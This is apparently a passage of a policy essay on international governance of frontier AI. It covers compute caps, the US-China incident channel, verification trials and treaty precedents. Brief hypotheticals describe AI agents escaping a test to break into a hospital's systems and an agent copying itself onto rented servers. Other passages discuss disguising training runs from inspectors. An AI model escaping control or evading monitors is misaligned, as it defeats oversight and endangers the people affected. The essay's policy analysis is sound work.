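- The cap lasts five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation proposes conditions for raising it, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.
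- If the parties accept the conditions, the cap rises in steps as the world meets them. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A party can withdraw at four months' notice if it cites extraordinary events.

A four-month notice period for withdrawal is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice would also give the other members four months to prepare to resume their own training. A state that wanted a head start on them would therefore do better to cheat than to withdraw, so an exit clause does not reduce the need for inspections.

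The eight cases Finke surveys, most of them arms-control or environmental treaties, mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. None specifies what would count as success and end the treaty. The United States used a withdrawal clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still do not accept that it has left.

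Good conditions for raising a cap are hard to write. A year without serious AI incidents is easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident, and a quiet year under the cap is weak evidence of what would happen without it. A panel of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments may weigh the risks differently and resent the loss of control. If the cap could rise only after a particular state had joined a global AI project, that state could block any increase by refusing to join.

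A fixed end date is also a problem because companies that expect no renewal will use the time under the cap to prepare to race afterward. Five years is also much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Finke's cap lets some research continue, but if compute keeps growing, the parties should review their monitoring long before the fifth year.

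### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did announce a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, which they described differently.

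| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Subject | "AI-related risks and benefits" | Risks and benefits of advanced AI |
| Next exchange | "In November" | "By November" |
| Channel | For "AI-related incidents" | For AI incidents |

The Chinese wording comes mainly from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and the American wording from *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement still used "artificial intelligence".

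On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this, and neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

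Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails", but Xinhua's account does not mention such an agreement. "Minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a shared safety test to a cap on training.

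The September announcements cover talks and notification, but not limits. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Talks between the governments beforehand might have led the company to use a safer test, and a limit could have forbidden the original one. If Washington notified Beijing within hours, Beijing would be less likely to mistake the accident for an attack.

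Rival states can talk without verification. Accident notifications depend on the sender's honesty, but a government has a good reason to report an accident that its rival might otherwise answer with force. It has less reason to report one the rival has not noticed, especially if the report would reveal how advanced its models are. Under a limit, a state must give up something it wants while its rival may be cheating, so a limit needs the detection and response in Gan's example. An incident channel could help investigators clear up a suspected breach, but it is weak evidence that either government would accept a limit.

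### Whether a pact needs trust

Supporters of a pact reply that rivals have never needed mutual trust to limit weapons. Gan cites Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union later limited their strategic weapons and inspected each other's compliance. In Gan's example, too, each state keeps the agreement only because it would not benefit from cheating.

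This answers the objection that the two governments distrust each other, but they might still refuse the inspections. Gan also cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. A full list of data centres would help inspectors but also help a rival plan sabotage. Gan's model includes the money spent on monitoring but not this loss of security, so its results are too favourable to an agreement.

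The sceptics can also point out that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. They can add that the Shenzhen meeting followed new US restrictions on advanced AI chips, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Controls built into chips could cause a further dispute, because countries that import chips would resist giving the countries that make them the power to switch the chips off.

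Trump's stated reason had nothing to do with verification, so better inspections alone would not have changed his answer. But governments can change their minds about a danger faster than engineers can build a monitoring system. If a serious incident made both governments want a limit in 2028, chip-based methods would probably not be ready, and they would have to rely on inspectors, informants and power meters. That is a good reason to develop the chip-based methods now, even if neither government would currently accept a limit.

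### Trials of verification

Ansari found no systematic test of whether a developer can disguise a training run from a workload classifier, and no published false-alarm rate for power monitoring. An experiment at one data centre could begin to fill both gaps. One team would train models at secret times and disguise the work as climate simulation or customer service. A second team would try to identify when training was taking place, using only the data inspectors would have. If it detected every one of 29 independent disguised runs, researchers could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than one in ten runs of that kind. They would also need to record how often it reported training when there was none.

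To test whether they can detect secret sites, two allied countries could each hide a cluster and let the other's agencies search for it. By repeating the exercise with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 chips, they could learn how small a cluster can be and still be found before it could finish a banned training run. Because allies are easier to search than rivals, they would learn more from failing to find a cluster than from finding one.

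The United States and China could each begin by opening one data centre, preferably one with old chips, to inspectors from the other country. The inspectors would try to confirm what the chips were doing, while the host's security staff recorded everything else the inspectors could have learned. This would give both governments an idea of how much inspections would compromise security, which Gan's model leaves out. The governments could also send unannounced practice alerts through the incident channel and measure how long an official with the authority to act took to reply.

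None of these trials would show whether the governments want a limit. Mediators could ask each government in private which limits it would accept if inspectors were certain to catch any breach within a month. If both named the same limit, better verification could make an agreement possible, but if either rejected every limit, verification would not be the main obstacle.

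## Which institutions fit which problem?

Even if two governments could verify a limit on AI, they would still need somebody to write it, revise it as the technology changed and respond to breaches. Governments have built institutions to do this for the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and the climate, with very different results.

### Three precedents

| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Climate | Frontier AI |
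|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to hold back | A small number of chemical companies | Nine nuclear-armed states, and others that could build a bomb | Almost everyone | A few leading developers, and others months behind |
| How visible the activity is | Very: the gases show up in air samples | Partly: inspectors can measure uranium, but states have hidden plants | Largely: fuel use is easy to estimate | Partly: large data centres are visible, new algorithms are not |
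| Cost of restraint | Low once substitutes existed | Low for secure states, high for threatened ones | High | Low for many safeguards, high for a long pause |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Slow | Better models every few months |
| Role of private firms | Made the chemicals and their substitutes | Mostly supply governments | Sell much of the fuel | Make most of the important decisions |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of the three. Every country has joined, and the world has almost stopped producing the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that did most of the damage to the ozone layer. Substitutes made this much easier. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, backed international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell replacements. An AI developer can likewise swap an insecure test environment for a secure one and still build the same model. But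 nothing substitutes for having the most capable model, so the ozone treaty is a better guide to common safeguards than to slowing development.

The treaty is also unusually adaptable. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for a chemical it already covers, and the new schedule binds them all without fresh ratification. They used this procedure to turn a planned 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996. An AI treaty would need such a procedure even more. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 million two years later, and a rule that covered only training runs above $50 million would no longer apply to it.

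The comparison with ozone fails on detection. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than legal sources could explain, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China. They did not need anyone's permission to take the samples. A secret AI project leaves no such trace in the air of other countries.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. Countries that cannot build frontier models might accept a similar trade of restraint for safe AI, but they would also remember that the nuclear powers still have their weapons despite that promise.

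IAEA inspectors aim to notice within about a month if highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 goes missing, roughly the amount a state would need for a bomb. Nobody can name an equivalent quantity of chips, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. The same arrangement for AI also could not be enforced against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because the IAEA reports serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where each of them can veto a response.

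Climate agreements show what countries will accept when restraint is expensive. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries. The United States never joined, and Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving, when its emissions were far above its target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and report on its progress. Nearly every country joined, but global carbon dioxide emissions were higher ten years later, and the United States has withdrawn twice. AI pledges of this kind would probably be just as easy to sign and to miss. Making up for a missed AI pledge could also be harder than cutting emissions further after missing a climate target, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

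Governments depend more heavily on private firms for information about AI than they did in any of these cases. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, that regulators mostly rely on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. They also estimate that the £100 million Britain promised its AI Safety Institute over two years is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

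### Four kinds of international body

In 2023 Lewis Ho and ten co-authors, several of them at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, sorted the work that international bodies might do into four models. They left open whether each should be a new organisation or become an extra task for an existing one.

| Problem | Proposed body | Existing models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and governments disagree about the risks | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific panels on climate and ozone | Little research to assess, and political pressure |
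| Countries have different safety rules, or undercut each other's | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Bodies for aviation, nuclear safeguards and money laundering | Slow standard-setting and reluctant members |
| Many countries lack access to advanced AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | The vaccine alliance Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
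| Developers do too little safety research | AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to the newest models |

The commission would provide shared knowledge. A recent assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) drew on 14,000 papers and the work of 234 scientists from 66 countries. Ho and colleagues found much less research on the risks from advanced AI, so a commission would have to encourage new studies as well as summarise existing ones. Governments and scientists approve the IPCC's key documents line by line, which makes them hard to disown but slow to produce. Ho and colleagues doubt that a broadly representative commission could reach a consensus on AI, and think a smaller advisory panel might keep up better. A commission would be most useful where two states would both hold back if they agreed about the danger, as in the earlier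 example of a worried state and a sceptical one.

The governance organisation would set common standards and could check compliance in several ways. The mildest is self-reporting, which countries do under the Paris Agreement. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, goes further and reviews each country's laws. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. The more intrusive the checks, the harder it is to get countries to agree to them. The organisation would also have to decide which models to cover, which is difficult because a frontier model can be outdated and widely available a year later.

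The collaborative would offer controlled access to capable AI models. The IAEA's fuel bank keeps uranium for countries whose normal supply fails, which gives them less reason to build enrichment plants. A country with guaranteed access to a capable model might similarly feel less need to train one. But a criminal can misuse a general-purpose model as it is, while reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. The collaborative would therefore do better to run the models itself than to hand over their weights. Ho and colleagues add that access alone would not help countries much if they lack the infrastructure and trained people to use it.

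The safety project would pay for joint research, which suits problems that one breakthrough could solve for everyone. Its researchers would need the newest models, which belong to a few companies. Hiring the best people away from those companies could also weaken safety work where the dangerous models are. This objection could be right even though some of the people who raised it worked for those companies.

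Only the governance organisation could enforce a limit on development, and only after governments had agreed on one. The other three would make AI safer or fairer without slowing it down.

### What present arrangements require

| Arrangement | What it asks for | Who is missing | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Safety controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Microsoft, Amazon, all foreign developers | No penalty |
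| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | The United States, China, Google, Meta | Not legally binding |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Steps that help a developer comply with the AI Act | Meta, which refused to sign in 2025 | No penalty under the code, but fines under the Act |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Shared testing methods and joint tests | China | No penalty |
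| UN scientific panel | A yearly report on the evidence | Nobody, since it reports to all UN members | Nothing to breach |

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the White House Accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch at which the other companies agreed to it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes President Trump calling it "morally binding". The one-page text leaves room for later legislation, though on the same day Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

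The Accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the six signers have since accepted. By 31 December each company should have a safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board review.

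These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has acted. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the standards are internal. If a company writes its own standard and hires its own auditor, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance with a weak rule. One standard for all six companies, with published audit results, would fix much of this without slowing anyone down. But Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

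France and Canada were among the six countries that signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the Accord, Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. When several voluntary agreements are on offer, a company can choose the promises it finds easiest to keep.

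The EU's code is the strongest of these arrangements because a law backs it. Wilkinson and colleagues call it "highly contested" and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure, although most major AI companies have signed it. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act if it offers its models in the EU, and the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, enough to change a decision about a $10 million safety test. But the EU's rules reach foreign developers only through its market, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that few other governments have copied its approach.

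The network of safety institutes, which ten members launched in November 2024, is more technical than the political declarations. It can help testers in Kenya and Japan get the same result from the same model, but it cannot make a developer hand the model over.

The UN panel is close to the commission that Ho and his co-authors proposed. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and their reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. A separate Global Dialogue lets all governments discuss AI. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. That is very little time, given that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was signed in 1968, seven years after the UN resolution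 that called for it. Within a year, countries could probably agree on principles or on rules for reporting accidents, but they are unlikely to agree on limits that are checked by inspections.

### Plans for when prevention fails

Most of these arrangements, like companies' own safety policies, are meant to prevent harm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that this focus leaves a gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each specify which abilities would require stronger safeguards for their own models, but their policies don't explain how they would work with each other, cloud companies and governments after something went wrong.

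Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers. Its developer wants to watch what it does, the cloud company wants to wipe the servers immediately, and the police want to preserve the evidence. Each plan makes sense alone, but they cannot all go ahead, and the three parties may not discover this until the agent has escaped.

Preparing together is a public good, so companies tend to do too little of it. They also like to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger would bind them in later negotiations with regulators. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites climate cooperation experiments in which contributions collapsed when people were unsure where the threshold for disaster lay, even though they wanted to avoid disaster.

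The remedy in Mengesha's paper is a public registry of response plans:

1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a model that escapes but cannot improve itself.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The registry compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
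4. Drills and real incidents lead to better scenarios.

Companies with good plans could get easier access to government contracts or public computing. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond might backfire, since a company with money at stake would prefer a trigger so high or vague that nobody could prove it had been met. An outside panel would have to set the triggers, or at least reject bad ones.

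Other fields already have parts of this system. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the IAEA has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. But the world's response to COVID-19 was disjointed despite these health rules, so a duty to report is not enough to ensure a coordinated response.

After the Medicare breach, OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. A plan with a named contact could have prevented most of that delay, but it would have done little to shorten the much longer delay before OpenAI sent the email.

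### Small clubs or everyone

A small group of countries can agree faster, but its rules may not cover the countries where the danger is. Restricting trade with outsiders is one way to make others join. Suppose twelve countries sell AI services to one another, and trade with each partner is worth 1 a year. Some of them form a club with a safety standard that costs each member 4, and members trade only with other members.

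| Other countries already in the club | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 7 | 0 |

A country gains by joining once eight others have joined. Members of a club of nine would therefore stay, and the remaining three countries would join, but members of a club of seven would leave.

Suppose one of the twelve is a large market, worth 7 to each of the others, and refuses to join. Even if the other eleven all joined, each would get 6 from the club but 7 from leaving it to trade with the large country, so the club would collapse. France, Canada and their partners in the Paris Call could not enforce a standard this way while the United States and China stayed out. If the United States or China led the club, access to its market would give other countries a reason to join.

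The Montreal Protocol began as a club of this kind, with 24 countries and the European Community signing on the first day. China and India joined only after the members set up a fund for poorer countries in 1990. Ho and colleagues warn that clubs can find it harder to enlist other countries later, and the ozone case suggests that founders should expect to change the terms. The Financial Action Task Force has only about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of countries on its public lists. No industry plays the banks' role for AI yet, although insurers or cloud companies might.

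Every country has a seat at the UN, but Wilkinson and colleagues fear that its need for consensus will reduce any AI agreement to whatever the least willing member accepts. They also describe Pax Silica, a US-led coalition based on shared interests in secure supply chains. A coalition that controlled much of the chip industry could make chip sales conditional on safety rules. But Pax Silica's purpose is economic advantage, and China might reasonably see such rules as another way to hold it back.

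The best number of member countries therefore depends on how their efforts combine. A few rich countries can fund a research breakthrough and give it to everyone else. A limit on the largest training runs has to start with the United States and China, which already have a dialogue on AI. Minimum standards for dangerous models eventually have to apply everywhere, so a club that writes them should say from the start how outsiders can join and who will pay. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that capable countries outside the main rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs" and broker such deals, though they admit that the countries with the most advanced AI are all competing.

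### One body or several

A single world AI organisation would make it clearer whom to contact in an emergency and harder to play institutions off against each other, but it would be slow to create. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) recommend strengthening the existing institutions that deal with AI and the coordination between them. They call this weak collection of institutions a "regime complex" and consider it the most realistic and most desirable foundation for AI governance, because flexible institutions can adapt to a fast-changing technology.

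The four bodies that Ho and his co-authors describe would also work badly as a single organization. Scientists who assess a risk need some distance from officials who negotiate over it. An agency that both promotes and polices a technology may go easy on its own projects, a criticism people have made of the IAEA. A research project for ten willing countries should not have to wait until 190 have approved an inspection system.

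A framework convention is a compromise between the two designs. Countries first agree on general aims and procedures, then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes a convention that would include a protocol on global public safety and security. Ozone and climate negotiators both used this design. The ozone convention of 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol two years later, while the climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol, which lost members, and the Paris Agreement, whose targets are voluntary. A framework makes it easier to add agreements, but it cannot reduce what countries give up by restraining themselves.

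The gaps between separate bodies are a real problem, as the signatures on the Accord and the Paris Call show. The sensible answer is for the bodies to share a few basics, such as one incident form, one severity scale and one list of emergency contacts, and for different groups of countries to handle the rest.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues are pessimistic about all these designs. They argue that the United States and China put national advantage first, other countries fear losing access to AI, and regulators lack the money and expertise to challenge companies. Rapid progress may therefore be possible only after a disaster that governments cannot ignore. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to nuclear safety treaties, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks.

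They do not want a crisis, but they want governments to have treaty texts, red lines, emergency powers and tools for shutting down models ready before one happens, because public attention soon moves on. Chernobyl supports this advice. Governments agreed on treaties quickly after the accident, partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on the same subjects. But the treaties did not limit what countries could build.

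COVID-19 killed far more people and produced a much slower response. Members of the World Health Organization took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they postponed one of its hardest questions, how to share pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them. Chatham House similarly proposes that governments draft AI treaties now and leave enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until they bring a treaty into force. That would make drafting easier but leave the most divisive questions to be settled during an emergency.

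The ozone treaty is a partial exception to the crisis theory. The 1985 discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica alarmed people, but governments acted before most of the expected harm had occurred. Strong evidence was enough to get them to act when restraint was cheap. Some AI safeguards, such as secure testing and prompt notice to victims, are also cheap, so governments may adopt them without a disaster, though a limit on development may require one.

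Events since July 2026 are consistent with this. Nobody died in the break-in at Hugging Face or the incidents that followed, and within five months there was an accord among American companies, a declaration in Paris and an incident channel between Washington and Beijing. None of the three carries a penalty. The incidents may not have caused all of them, but the pattern suggests that minor harm leads governments to do little more than make promises.

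A crisis could also make rivals less willing to cooperate. If an AI system shut down a power grid and each government blamed the other, both might speed up their AI programmes. A crisis that killed most of humanity might leave nobody able to act on its lessons. Governments should prepare for a crisis, since contact lists and draft treaties cost little, but they shouldn't wait for one before adopting the cheaper safeguards.

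### Research on institutions

Researchers could use simulated crises to test whether it helps to draft a treaty in advance. Teams of officials from several countries would each face the same AI disaster, and half the teams, chosen at random, would receive a draft treaty beforehand. If those teams agreed faster but left out enforcement, the draft would have led to a quicker but weaker agreement. Another group of teams could receive a draft that included enforcement terms, to test whether those terms delayed the talks.

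To test the Accord's audits, a university could plant known faults in a model and its records and hire several auditing firms to examine them. If the firms found very different faults, companies could choose a lenient auditor. Economists could ask officials in countries outside the AI race to choose between hypothetical agreements that offered different mixes of AI access, money, trade and voting rights. Their choices would show what it might take to persuade those countries to join.

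Blomquist and colleagues ended their March 2025 paper with more than two dozen research questions on AI safety as a global public good. Many of these questions, such as which freedoms institutions must protect, are too broad for a single study. The table turns some of their themes into narrower questions and adds others that the events of 2026 have raised.

| Problem | Needed function | Present gap | Research question |
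|---|---|---|---|
| Governments disagree about the danger | Shared assessment of the evidence | The UN panel cannot make developers reveal unpublished results | Do officials from rival states move closer together after reading the same evidence? |
| Developers endanger outsiders | Common standards and independent checks | Signers of the Accord write their own standards | Do different auditors find the same planted faults? |
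| The least careful country sets the risk | Minimum rules everywhere, with help for poorer countries | No body certifies countries' AI rules | Which minimum rules would have prevented the incidents of 2026, and what would they cost a poor country? |
| Rivals race each other | A verified limit that members can revise quickly | Washington and Beijing have agreed only to talk and to report incidents | How often would members have to revise a limit to keep up with falling training costs? |
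| Developers do too little safety research | Joint funding and rules for sharing results | No large international fund for it exists | Which safety results can rivals share without making each other's models more capable? |
| Most countries have no frontier developer | Controlled access to safe models | Access depends mainly on American and Chinese companies | Would guaranteed access persuade governments to accept inspections? |
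| A failure spreads across many organisations | Agreed response plans | Nobody compares the plans of companies and governments | Do joint drills shorten the time between detection and response? |
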